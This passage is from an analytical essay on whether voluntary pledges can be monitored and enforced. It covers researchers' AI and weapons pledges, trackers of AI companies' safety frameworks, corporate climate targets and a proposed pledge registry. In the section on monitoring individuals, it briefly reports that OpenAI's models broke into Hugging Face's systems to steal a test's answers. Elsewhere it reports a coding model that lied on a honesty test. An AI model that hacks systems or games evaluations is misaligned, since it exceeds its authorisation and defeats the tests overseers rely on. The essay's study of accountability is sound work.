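The lenient reading fits the words better, but the strict reading is closer to why anybody would sign. The strict reading needs a limit, because otherwise a signer supports these weapons by paying taxes to a government that buys them. A sensible limit would require that the signer knows about the use and that their own work contributes to it, but the text contains no such requirement. Two sincere signers at the same company could therefore behave in opposite ways, and neither could show that the other had broken the promise.

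The American Mathematical Society handled the word "support" better. Shulman reports in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that 57% of the members who voted backed a resolution that the society "will lend no support to the Star Wars program". That wording alone would be just as vague, but the resolution also barred anyone representing the society from seeking Star Wars funding, which left members to argue only about what else counted as support.

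### When a narrow promise misses its purpose

People can keep a narrow promise to the letter and still defeat its purpose. Some American universities in the 1980s had policies against classified or military research on campus. Greg LeRoy, writing in the same issue of *Science for the People* as Nadis, describes how the Houston Area Research Center helped its member universities get around them. Military programmes went first to the centre, which split them into classified and unclassified parts and subcontracted the unclassified part to the university. After enough rewriting, many professors didn't know the Pentagon was paying for their work.

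The SDI pledge had a similar gap. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona who worked on optical computing with Air Force money, told Nadis that he could have drawn "a fine line" and refused only Star Wars money. He moved to medical imaging instead. A pledge that names a program can also go out of date. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI Organization the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, and a signer who then took its money could have made the technically true claim that it wasn't SDI money.

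Stating a pledge's purpose helps with both problems. Because the SDI pledge's signers explained that they objected to missile defence, a reasonable person could see that the pledge still applied after the programme was renamed. But if signers also promise to serve the purpose, the commitment becomes vague again. The purpose works better as a guide for settling doubtful cases, but someone has to settle them, and none of the three texts names an interpreter. The organisers of the Public Library of Science letter took on that role when they relaxed its terms, which illustrates the risk of giving it to people who want the campaign to look successful.

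Review dates let signers replace a name or a technical threshold before it becomes useless. They also give signers a convenient time to leave. A commitment with review dates may still be better than one with no end, because people can stop keeping an open-ended promise without ever deciding to.

### Rewriting "I will not contribute to unsafe AI"

Almost any AI researcher could sign this sentence, even one about to train the world's most dangerous model who believes it is safe. A testable version might read as follows.

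> Until 31 December 2029 I will not write code for, or supervise, the training of any AI model that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the developer has publicly promised to have an outside body test whether the model can help people make biological weapons, and to publish the results before release. This applies whether I am an employee, contractor or paid adviser. Every January I will ask my employer in writing whether my work falls under this promise. If it does, or if the developer breaks its own promise, I will stop within 30 days and announce it. I may still fix security flaws in models already in use. My purpose is to stop companies releasing dangerous models untested. A panel of three named people will settle doubtful cases, and each January it may lower the computing threshold but not raise it.

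| Change | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe AI" becomes large models without a promised outside test | Outsiders can check the developer's promise | Smaller models, other dangers and badly run tests |
| "Contribute" becomes writing code for training or supervising it | The signer knows which tasks to refuse | Published research that a company later uses |
| "I" covers contracting and paid advice | Changing job title doesn't help | Unpaid advice to friends |
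| An end date | The signer can fulfil the promise | Any hold on the signer in 2030 |
| A yearly question and a 30-day limit | Ignorance is a weaker excuse | Up to a year of forbidden work before the signer asks |
| An exception for security flaws | Users don't suffer for the signer's principles | Employers may relabel other work as security |
| A purpose and a panel | Someone can deal with loopholes | The signer has to trust the panel |

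The yearly question addresses a problem with another pledge from the 1980s, whose signers promised not to "engage knowingly" in research and teaching that would further biological and chemical weapons. The word "knowingly" protects honest people whose funding has passed through several hands, but it also rewards those who avoid asking where the money came from.

The panel can lower the threshold because the number of operations will soon be out of date. If the computing needed to produce a model of the same ability halves each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need an eighth of that, 1.25 × 10²⁵, after three years. A signer could then build it without breaking the original promise, and by then the panel should have cut the threshold to about the same figure.

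Far fewer people would sign the long version, because it would require someone at a company that refuses outside testing to resign within a month. Many people who sincerely oppose unsafe AI would decide they can't afford to.

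## Public monitoring: trackers, registries and what they can detect

Precise wording makes a breach detectable, but someone still has to look for it. A monitor has to list who promised what, decide what would count as a breach, gather evidence, let the signer reply, publish the result and keep it up to date. Nonprofits and academics have tried this with AI companies, which are much easier to monitor than individual researchers, and found most of the steps harder than they look.

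### Listing the promises

A tracker's list of commitments can itself be wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card currently covering nine AI companies, counts the staff who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*: six at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. The stated reason is that endorsement "publicly commits organizations and individuals to restraint". But the statement is a petition, so a monitor who relied on the index could report breaches of a promise that nobody made.

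The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are easier to list because the UK Government has an official page for them, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies agreed to them in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

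### What counts as falling short

The frameworks were due by 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the sixteen original signers. Ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, keeps a simpler list of which companies have published a framework. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published one by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signers that had not. It places IBM and Samsung between the two groups because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness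 in China* counts eight of the twenty signers as failing to honour the commitment.

| Standard | Signers that fell short |
|---|---|
| Publicly fulfilled every component, February 2025 | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Published a framework for severe risks, late 2025 | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Published a framework or something related, late 2025 | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Some of the difference is due to companies that published late. xAI's first draft, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version followed in August. But the last two rows describe the same companies at about the same time, and differ only in how the monitor treats IBM and Samsung.

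By June 2026, two years after the summit, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still hadn't published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. Mistral told Axios that the index's method penalises companies that release their models openly, and that customers can build in their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

Checking whether a document exists is easy and reliable, but it doesn't show whether a company has kept the most demanding part of its promise. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. The institute's reviewers reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. On a list of published frameworks, all four would still count as having kept their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers'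 Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) went further and assessed the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria. The assessment is useful for showing what each company has committed to do, but a company can write an excellent framework and not follow it.

### Evidence that companies choose to release

The most careful scoring of AI companies' conduct covers an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on subjects such as safety testing, security and watermarking. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched for public documents, released by each company before the end of 2024, that showed it had met each indicator. Two people separately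 scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed disagreements.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Scores varied even more between promises than between companies.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 100% |
| Set up or join a forum for sharing information | 100% |
| Watermark or label AI-made audio and images | 92% |
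| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 17% |
| Share information with the government | 13% |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0% |

(The paper also gives 22.9% for model weights, but 17% is the figure that fits its counts for individual companies.)

Companies scored highest on commitments that were also good marketing, such as publicizing what their models can do, or that required almost no action. All sixteen got the point for a forum because they belonged to a government-run consortium. Most of the watermarking marks went to the eight companies that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark, though the other eight still averaged 84%. Scores were low for model weights and government contacts, where the work mostly happens out of public view.

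A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, and only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish any. Suppose 60% of companies protect their model weights properly and half of those say so in public. The average score would be 30%, and 43% of the companies with a zero (30 out of 70) would be keeping their promise. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a company's security would help attackers.

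The scores can also overstate how well companies keep their commitments. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because they could not tell from a promise to "protect children" how much was enough. The two scorers agreed on only 76% of the initial scores, and vague wording was a main reason for their disagreements.

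High scores also aren't evidence that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fit the promises better, which would be a selection effect.

### Replies without a referee

Surveying companies produces information that no outsider could find, but only from those that respond. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Anthropic answered that it had fully implemented most of its framework. The institute cannot verify such answers and says it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

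Other replies lead to disputes that nobody has the authority to settle. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several that The Midas Project took part in or followed. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. The company's framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developers don't want, for any model in that class. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, but two outside critics found the wording entirely clear.

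Numerical thresholds don't necessarily prevent disputes over whether a commitment was kept. xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The dispute then became about which models the threshold covered.

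Google's case shows why monitors should follow up on a company's first answer. In February 2026 Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think reasoning mode, and Gallagher's organisation asked whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on an older model and that the older evaluations applied, then added, when pressed, that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released a new model, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on it. If so, the first reply was wrong, and a monitor that published it without following up would have mistakenly cleared the company.

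### Publishing and keeping up

Grades attract readers, but they suggest a precision that even the graders may not believe in. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a tracker called AI Lab Watch, wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and that the scorecard was mostly a collection of information. Institutions that publish grades also tend to have views on the issues they grade. Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk. Its findings can still be correct, but its advocacy is a good reason to publish the evidence beside the grade, so that readers who distrust the grader can still use the evidence.

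Trackers can also lapse without notice. AI Lab Watch was an exception, since Stein-Perlman posted a notice that he had stopped maintaining it as of September 2025. The site was one person's unfunded project, and many trackers are run this way, which makes them fragile.

The promises themselves also change. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, OpenAI removed a provision from its safety framework in April 2025 without mentioning the removal in the document's list of changes. Some companies' climate targets have disappeared from view in a similar way. Software can detect such changes. Open Terms Archive, for example, checks 56 policy documents from AI services twice a day. Using the same software to monitor every safety framework would cost very little, and people could then concentrate on working out what the edits mean.

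### When the subject is a person

A researcher's publications, employer and public statements are usually easy to find, so outsiders can monitor a promise about publishing, like the Elsevier boycott, or a promise never to work for a particular company. They can tell very little about whether someone is keeping a promise not to help train a certain kind of model. They can find out that a signer works at OpenAI, but not whether that person works on training code or on security, and the signer has probably agreed to keep that confidential.

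Internal work occasionally becomes visible by accident, but monitors can't rely on such accidents to detect forbidden work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

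Existing signature lists, including those for the Elsevier boycott, the Never Again pledge and the Future of Life Institute's open letters, record who signed but not what they did next. The Future of Life Institute filters signatures by email verification, spam checks and human review, and marks some as verified after contacting the signer or finding a public declaration, so its lists are good evidence that a person signed. There doesn't seem to be any public registry that tracks AI researchers' individual commitments over time, although a small one could easily have escaped notice.

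One likely reason is that many AI employees don't want to be on a list. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a July 2026 copy of the public signature list from that employees' petition, shows that 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous. Google and OpenAI staff wrote a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and about half of the roughly 450 signers withheld their names (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). More than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed a letter about AI (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter warning the company’s AI*). All three letters made requests of other people, and it is much more frightening to sign a pledge that a stranger would check every year.

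### A workable registry

A registry could still work if it tried to check less than the company trackers do. The UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme whose participants commit to ten principles of responsible conduct, is a helpful model. Participants have to report on their progress, and according to the scheme's *Company Information* pages, they alone are responsible for what the reports say. The scheme does check whether a report arrives. One page lists the Seoul Business Agency as "Non-Communicating" because its report was overdue. Another shows that the scheme expelled the Seoul Metropolitan Government for "failure to communicate progress".

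This check can detect when people stop reporting, but not when they file false reports. Many pledges end with people no longer reporting, so even this modest check would have helped Giving What We Can, which kept counting people as active pledgers after they had stopped recording donations.

For AI researchers, the registrar would first confirm each signer's identity. A video call or a code posted on the signer's own website would be better than a work email, which proves employment but which the employer may be able to read. The registry would then store the pledge's exact text, signing date and end date.

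Every January the signer would choose one of four answers: I kept the promise, I broke it, it didn't apply to my work this year, or I can't say because of confidentiality. The last answer must be available and not count as a breach, because otherwise honest people with strict contracts would look worse than people who lied.

Anyone could challenge an answer, but only with public documents or the signer's public statements. The challenger would have to quote both the clause and the evidence that the signer broke it, much as Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* ties a score to a quoted passage from a company document. Two people would judge each challenge separately. Working for a disliked company would count as evidence of a breach only if the pledge ruled it out.

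The signer would then get 30 days to reply in private before anything was published. Suppose the registry has 1,000 signers, 50 of whom break their pledge in a year. Public evidence correctly implicates 15 of the 50, but it also wrongly implicates 2% of the other 950, which is 19 people. Without a right of reply, the registry would publish 34 accusations, more than half of them false. If replies clear 17 of the 19 innocent people and wrongly clear 3 of the 15 guilty ones, it would publish 14 accusations, 12 of them true. The chance of detecting a breach falls from 30% to 24%, but reducing false accusations from 19 to 2 seems well worth that loss.

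When someone leaves, the registry would record the date and, if they like, their reason. If someone misses two reports, it would add an entry reading "stopped reporting", so that even an unannounced lapse has a date on record. The registry would correct its mistakes on the page where they appeared.

### Harassment, law and lost signers

An employer deciding whom to promote could use a list of people who refuse certain work, and harassers could target people listed as having broken their word. The registry's operators can leave out contact details, make the employer's name optional and not rank anybody, but they can't control copies. The copy that akrolsmir made of the petition list will survive whatever the organisers do to the original, and signers should know about this risk before they sign.

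Falsely stating that a named researcher broke a promise could also be defamatory, and in England the registry would have to prove that the statement was true. This is another reason to publish the documents and the signer's reply, and to avoid words like "dishonest". Privacy law creates a more awkward problem. The UN Global Compact will redact personal information from a report, but it keeps the profiles of former participants. Under European data protection law, a person can often withdraw consent and ask for deletion, so a registry that relied on consent alone might have to erase the exit entries that make it useful. It would need legal advice on this before collecting any names.

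Monitoring may also put people off signing. If 1,000 researchers signed an unmonitored pledge and it changed the behaviour of 10% of them, that would be 100 people. If only 400 signed a monitored version, it would have to change the behaviour of more than a quarter of them to do better. Those 400 would probably also be the researchers who least needed a pledge, so the registry could show high compliance even though the pledge had changed very little.

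As a compromise, the registrar can know every name while the public sees only how many signers gave each answer, as in the anonymous tallies that some conditional pledges use. The organisers of the Google and OpenAI letter similarly verified that every signer was a current employee and let half of them stay anonymous. But outsiders can't challenge an anonymous signer, so monitoring then depends on honest self-reports and on colleagues.

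### What insiders add

Colleagues can see work that outsiders can't. In year four of the first section's example, the researcher gains 80 by breaking the pledge and keeps the pledge only if the chance of detection is above 37.5%. The registry's 24% would not be enough. But if co-workers noticed and objected to one in five of the breaches that public evidence missed, the chance would rise to 39% (1 − 0.76 × 0.8), just enough for the researcher to keep the pledge if the penalty were the same. The co-workers wouldn't have to tell the public, because losing colleagues' respect is a large part of S for many people.

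Going public is much riskier. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, wrote in an open letter that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. Six signed anonymously, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. A written policy doesn't remove the risk. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper, but faults Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids criticism of the company.

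Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal or dangerous, and breaking a voluntary promise is often neither. When a law requires companies to follow their published frameworks, as California's now does for the largest developers, an employee who reports a breach of the framework is also reporting a breach of the law. Such a law doesn't protect someone who reports that a colleague has broken a personal pledge. A registry shouldn't encourage such reports much anyway, since it would be asking people to inform on their friends and perhaps to reveal trade secrets. A private tip could justify asking the signer a question, but it should never be enough for a public entry.

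## What happened to corporate climate pledges

During the 2010s, more than a thousand companies voluntarily promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a stated percentage by 2020. Unlike most researchers' pledges, these promises had a numerical target and a deadline. The companies also reported their progress to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from firms, so it is possible to see how the promises turned out.

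### How the 2020 targets ended

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose own operations produced about 5% of the world's annual emissions. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of the emissions from a company's operations or from the energy it bought. On average, the companies had promised to cut emissions by 24%.

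| Outcome | How the researchers identified it | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | The company reported full progress or marked the target "achieved" | 633 (60.8%) |
| Failed | The company was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had fallen short | 88 (8.5%) |
| Disappeared | The company last reported on the target before 2021, when it hadn't yet met it | 320 (30.7%) |

A company with several targets was counted as failed if it failed any of them, and as disappeared only if it had neither achieved nor failed another target. A company that met one target and quietly dropped another is therefore among the 633 counted as achieving their targets. The sample also leaves out companies that stopped reporting to CDP, so silent lapses were probably more common than the table shows.

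Some of the 320 companies had replaced their target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Others seem to have dropped a target they were going to miss. The companies kept reporting their emissions, so Jiang and colleagues could check many of the abandoned targets against the 2020 figures. They found that 63% of the companies they checked would have missed their targets. If that rate holds for all 320, about 202 companies missed their targets without reporting it, and the share that missed rises from 8.5% to 28%.

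The pandemic can't explain most of the disappearances of climate targets, since only 15% happened in 2020. For example, when 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention its target for that year and contained new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Surprisingly, targets disappeared more often in countries that require companies to disclose environmental information (34%, against 22% elsewhere). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find dropping a target less damaging than missing it. This is only a guess, since these countries differ in many other ways, but if it is right, mandatory reporting may not stop companies from silently dropping their targets.

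### Who noticed the failures

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 companies acknowledged missing them, and 16 of those did so in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Twelve companies in the whole sample issued press releases about whether they had met their targets, and all twelve had.

The press covered the outcomes of 48 achieved targets, three failed targets and no targets that had disappeared. The three failed targets belonged to FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, which had all admitted the failure in their own reports. Journalists covered three of the 26 companies that admitted failing and none of the 62 that did not, so companies that wanted to avoid bad publicity had a reason not to report a failure.

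The researchers then checked whether companies were penalized for missing their targets. They measured whether share prices or trading volumes moved unusually in the three days around each of three events: CDP's release of the 2020 results to investors in October 2021, the publication of a failed company's sustainability report, and press coverage of an outcome. They found no significant reaction to failure. Compared with companies that met their targets, those that failed also had no significant increase in environmental proposals from shareholders, worsening of environmental news coverage or drop in environmental scores from two rating agencies in 2021.

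Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the general lack of penalties for missed targets. Investors might have reacted earlier, when companies fell behind schedule, or forgiven them because the targets were ambitious or because of disruption from the pandemic. Emissions might also matter little in some industries. None of these explained the lack of penalties, although one rating agency gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

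The tests could have missed a small or slow penalty. Only 88 companies had failed, and the data stopped in 2021, perhaps too early to include shareholder proposals at the next annual meeting. Kraft Heinz and FedEx both received environmental proposals the following year, and their shares did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected in the days around the news articles. Two cases are weak evidence, since share prices fall for many reasons, but investors may well care about a missed target when they hear about it. In the first section's model, S could be substantial while p is close to zero, because if 290 companies missed their targets, the press reported only about 1% of them.

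### Credit for announcing a target

Companies benefited from announcing their 2020 targets. Jiang and colleagues found that the long-term tone of environmental news about them improved, and both rating agencies raised their environmental scores. But the press covered the announcements of only 89 companies, 9% of the sample, and the outcomes of 51.

Shareholders reacted less favorably. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), a later paper by the same three researchers, examined 2,417 announcements made between 2006 and 2023. Over the five days around an announcement, the company's shares did about 0.24% worse than expected. The shortfall was larger for companies whose promises were more credible, for example because an outside firm had checked their emissions data. Companies with larger shortfalls also later cut their emissions more, relative to their size. Investors apparently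 believed some of the promises and expected them to be expensive to keep.

Companies now have worse incentives than if nobody had believed their pledges. A company that intends to keep its pledge sees its share price fall, while one that doesn't can still get the better rating. Companies that set their 2020 targets later tended to have worse environmental records, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that some had noticed that missing a target had no consequences. Another possible explanation is that the cleanest companies set their targets first.

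### Harder targets and outside approval

Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016), in *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion*, found that companies with harder carbon targets completed a higher percentage of them. Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow treaties would suggest the opposite, that companies keep easy targets and miss hard ones. The link between difficulty and completion was weaker when companies offered monetary incentives. A possible explanation for the link, from psychologists who study goals, is that difficult, specific goals make people work harder and pay more attention.

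The obvious problem is selection, since a company can choose an ambitious target it was already on course to meet. Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025) raise this objection in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* and add that some companies pick targets they can complete within a year. They also describe work by Dahlmann and colleagues, who linked real reductions to targets for total emissions. A target for emissions per unit of output is easier to meet, because a growing company can meet it and still emit more.

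Outside approval should stop companies from choosing convenient targets. The main approver is the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity that checks whether a company's target fits the goals of the Paris climate agreement. In a panel of over 700 companies, Sun and colleagues compared those with SBTi-approved targets to similar companies without them. A small group of early adopters improved four to five years after adopting, but the average effect wasn't significant. The companies with the lowest emissions for their industry seemed to benefit, while the worst polluters did not improve. Most adopters had joined in 2020 or 2021, so a larger effect may still appear.

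Other studies disagree with each other. *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) reviews twenty of them. Gehrke and colleagues found emissions 4% to 15% lower at companies with science-based targets. Berg and colleagues found no reduction after controlling for whether an outside firm had checked the emissions data, but found that companies that paid for such checks cut their emissions intensity by 3.3%. Bolay and colleagues found that companies with more ambitious targets made less progress, except when SBTi had approved the targets.

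That last result is hard to reconcile with Ioannou and colleagues' finding. Jiang and colleagues found no link between ambition and failure among the 2020 targets, so difficult targets don't seem more likely to fail, but the evidence that difficulty helps is weak.

### SBTi's missed deadlines

Many companies first promise SBTi that they will set a target, then have 24 months to submit one. Until January 2023, SBTi quietly deleted companies that missed this deadline from its public list. Kaspereit had to reconstruct the deletions from archived copies of the website, and calculates that a researcher who relied on a single copy of the list could have missed up to a quarter of the companies.

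SBTi announced a stricter policy in November 2022. Companies that missed the deadline would stay on the list with the label "Commitment Removed". SBTi wrote in its *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023) that this would discourage commitments without action. Companies had until 31 January 2023 to leave without the label, but few did. In Kaspereit's data, the number of companies that had silently disappeared from the list rose only from 68 to 79.

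The largest batch of labels came in March 2024, after a deadline for companies in a campaign called Business Ambition for 1.5°C. According to SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024), 1,045 companies had joined between June 2019 and October 2021, and the final analysis covered 971. Of these, 818 (84%) had set a target or were waiting for approval, while 284 (29%) had at least one commitment removed. The percentages add up to more than 100% because about 140 companies had set a target for the next five to ten years but missed the deadline for a net-zero target. (Net zero means cutting emissions almost completely and balancing whatever remains by removing carbon from the air.)

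The 84% figure makes the companies' record look somewhat better than it was. The analysis left out companies that had merged, were waiting for rules for their industry, or had withdrawn silently before the stricter policy took effect. If every excluded company counted as a failure, the figure would be 78%. Both figures measure only whether companies named a target, which is much easier than meeting one. Of the 590 companies that had committed to a net-zero target, 60% set one or were waiting for approval.

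SBTi's *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024) reported 239 removed net-zero commitments. Microsoft, Unilever, Diageo and Marks & Spencer were among the companies affected, according to edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges*. "Scope 3" refers to emissions by a company's suppliers and customers, which the company can't directly control, and 54% of the companies that answered SBTi's survey called them a barrier to setting a net-zero target. A company whose commitment was removed may still be trying to cut emissions. Microsoft, for example, had also announced in 2020 that it would become carbon negative by 2030.

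Some companies told SBTi that they had lost track of their commitment when staff left, and some learned of it only from the final reminders. These were silent lapses, since nobody at the company had decided to drop the commitment. About 9% of the companies that had committed submitted their targets in the last three months before the deadline. SBTi both sent many reminders and threatened companies with the label in those months, so it's unclear which worked. It would be worth finding out, because reminders take less effort and offend nobody.

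Companies can keep claiming credit despite the labels. Pii-Tuulia Nikula, a researcher in New Zealand, told RNZ (2025) that several companies there had left the scheme without announcing it, and that at least one was still promoting an expired target. Kaspereit noticed that companies no longer on the list sometimes still called their targets "science-based" without mentioning SBTi. Air New Zealand, by contrast, announced in 2024 that it would not meet its 2030 target, and the announcement made headlines.

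### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance started in April 2021. Its members promised to bring the emissions they financed through loans and investments to net zero by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to Terra Daily.

The alliance began losing members in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Six large American banks left, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, and Canadian and Japanese banks followed. In April 2025 the alliance gave its members more flexibility, as Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports. On 27 August its steering group asked the remaining members to vote on replacing the alliance with a set of guidelines. They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October 2025.

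Political and legal pressure probably started the departures. The alliance had lasted more than three years before the election, and the first large group of banks to leave was American. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some US lawmakers alleged membership broke antitrust law, which restricts coordination among competitors. Because the allegation concerned membership, a bank could remove the legal risk by leaving, even if it kept its own climate target.

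The Canadian and Japanese departures are harder to explain this way. Large banks in both countries do business in the United States, so American lawmakers could still worry them. But they also had less reason to stay once their biggest competitors had left. Suppose the benefit of membership to a bank is 40 while the big American banks belong, and 15 after they leave. An American bank for which the political and legal drawbacks are 50 leaves at once. A Canadian bank for which they are 20 stays at first, and leaves after the Americans do. It would have stayed if there had been no pressure, or if the Americans had stayed despite it.

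Some banks may just have found their promises inconvenient. Kaspereit notes that Standard Chartered, HSBC, ABN Amro and BNP Paribas withdrew commitments to SBTi in 2023, well before the election, and that the press reported similar justifications, such as a continuing need to finance fossil fuels.

Nobody seems to have separated the effect of pressure from the effect of other banks leaving. A study could compare banks that do equal amounts of business in America but have different competitors at home, and check whether each bank left soon after its competitors did. If banks with almost no American business also left soon after their competitors, that would be good evidence that departures can spread without pressure. For now, the most plausible account is that pressure pushed out the first banks and their departure made it much easier for others to follow.

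Asset managers had a similar alliance, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative. It suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. It was the first of two such groups to stop that year, according to ESG Dive (2025). In October the initiative announced that it would no longer ask members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

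### Corporate targets in 2026

Net-zero targets are still very common. *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) counts 1,276 commitments among 1,974 large companies by 2024, up from 34 in 2019. But the count is a running total of announcements, so it can't fall when a company drops its target.

Dietz and Hastreiter also compared companies that had adopted net-zero targets with similar ones that hadn't yet. The adopters' emissions seemed to fall slightly in the following years, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Adopters did improve at some of the more demanding kinds of climate planning. That improvement began in the year before they announced their targets, so either they were preparing for the announcement or they would have improved anyway.

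Most of these targets are for around 2050, and a company can have good reason to wait. A steel company, for example, may want to see which technologies get cheaper before it rebuilds its furnaces. But an insincere company would also wait. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, and SBTi's approval may become less helpful for doing so. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) warns that SBTi's new rules are so flexible that approval might not distinguish ambitious targets from ones that meet only the most basic requirements.

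In *Behind Schedule* (2023), Aldy, Bolton and colleagues found that 72% of companies were behind on the emissions cuts they had committed to. Some will catch up, since companies often make cuts in large steps, but others may well stop mentioning their targets as 2030 gets closer.

### What this means for researchers' pledges

Researchers also get most of the credit for a pledge when they sign it. Journalists reported who signed the autonomous weapons pledge in 2018, but they don't write about signers who are still keeping it in 2026. A pledge campaign could announce in advance when it will publish results, as companies do with their earnings. Jiang and colleagues recommend this for climate targets, and the registry's January report would do the same for researchers' pledges.

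The press treatment of companies that missed their climate pledges is a warning for anyone running a registry of researchers' commitments. If the registry publicises signers who admit breaking a commitment but ignores those who stop reporting, signers will stop reporting. It should show "stopped reporting" at least as prominently as an admitted breach.

Distant deadlines are a problem for researchers mainly when a pledge depends on a future event. Someone who promises to resign if AI reaches a certain level of danger can get credit for the promise for years before having to act on it. But someone who promises not to build a certain weapon can keep that promise completely from the first day, and so can't claim to be behind schedule but catching up.

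Researchers probably let their pledges lapse silently even more often than companies do. For every company that reported missing its 2020 target, between three and four stopped reporting on theirs, even though they were still filling in CDP's questionnaire. Most researchers who sign a pledge never have to fill in anything. They also don't produce anything as measurable as emissions, so nobody could later work out how many of the silent ones had failed, as Jiang and colleagues did for companies.

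Shareholders mostly didn't punish companies for missing their climate targets, so it matters less than it might seem that researchers have no shareholders. Researchers are also less likely than companies to lose track of a promise when somebody changes jobs, and a yearly email would help those who still lose track.

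## Penalties for breaking a pledge: reputation, deposits and law

Nobody can fine a researcher for breaking an ordinary pledge, but the researcher can still damage their reputation, forfeit a deposit or, in a few cases, lose a lawsuit.

### When a bad reputation is costly

Breaking a pledge damages a signer's reputation in a way that matters only if people who control something the signer wants notice the breach and agree that it was one. For example, investors can't punish a company for missing its climate target if they never hear that it did.

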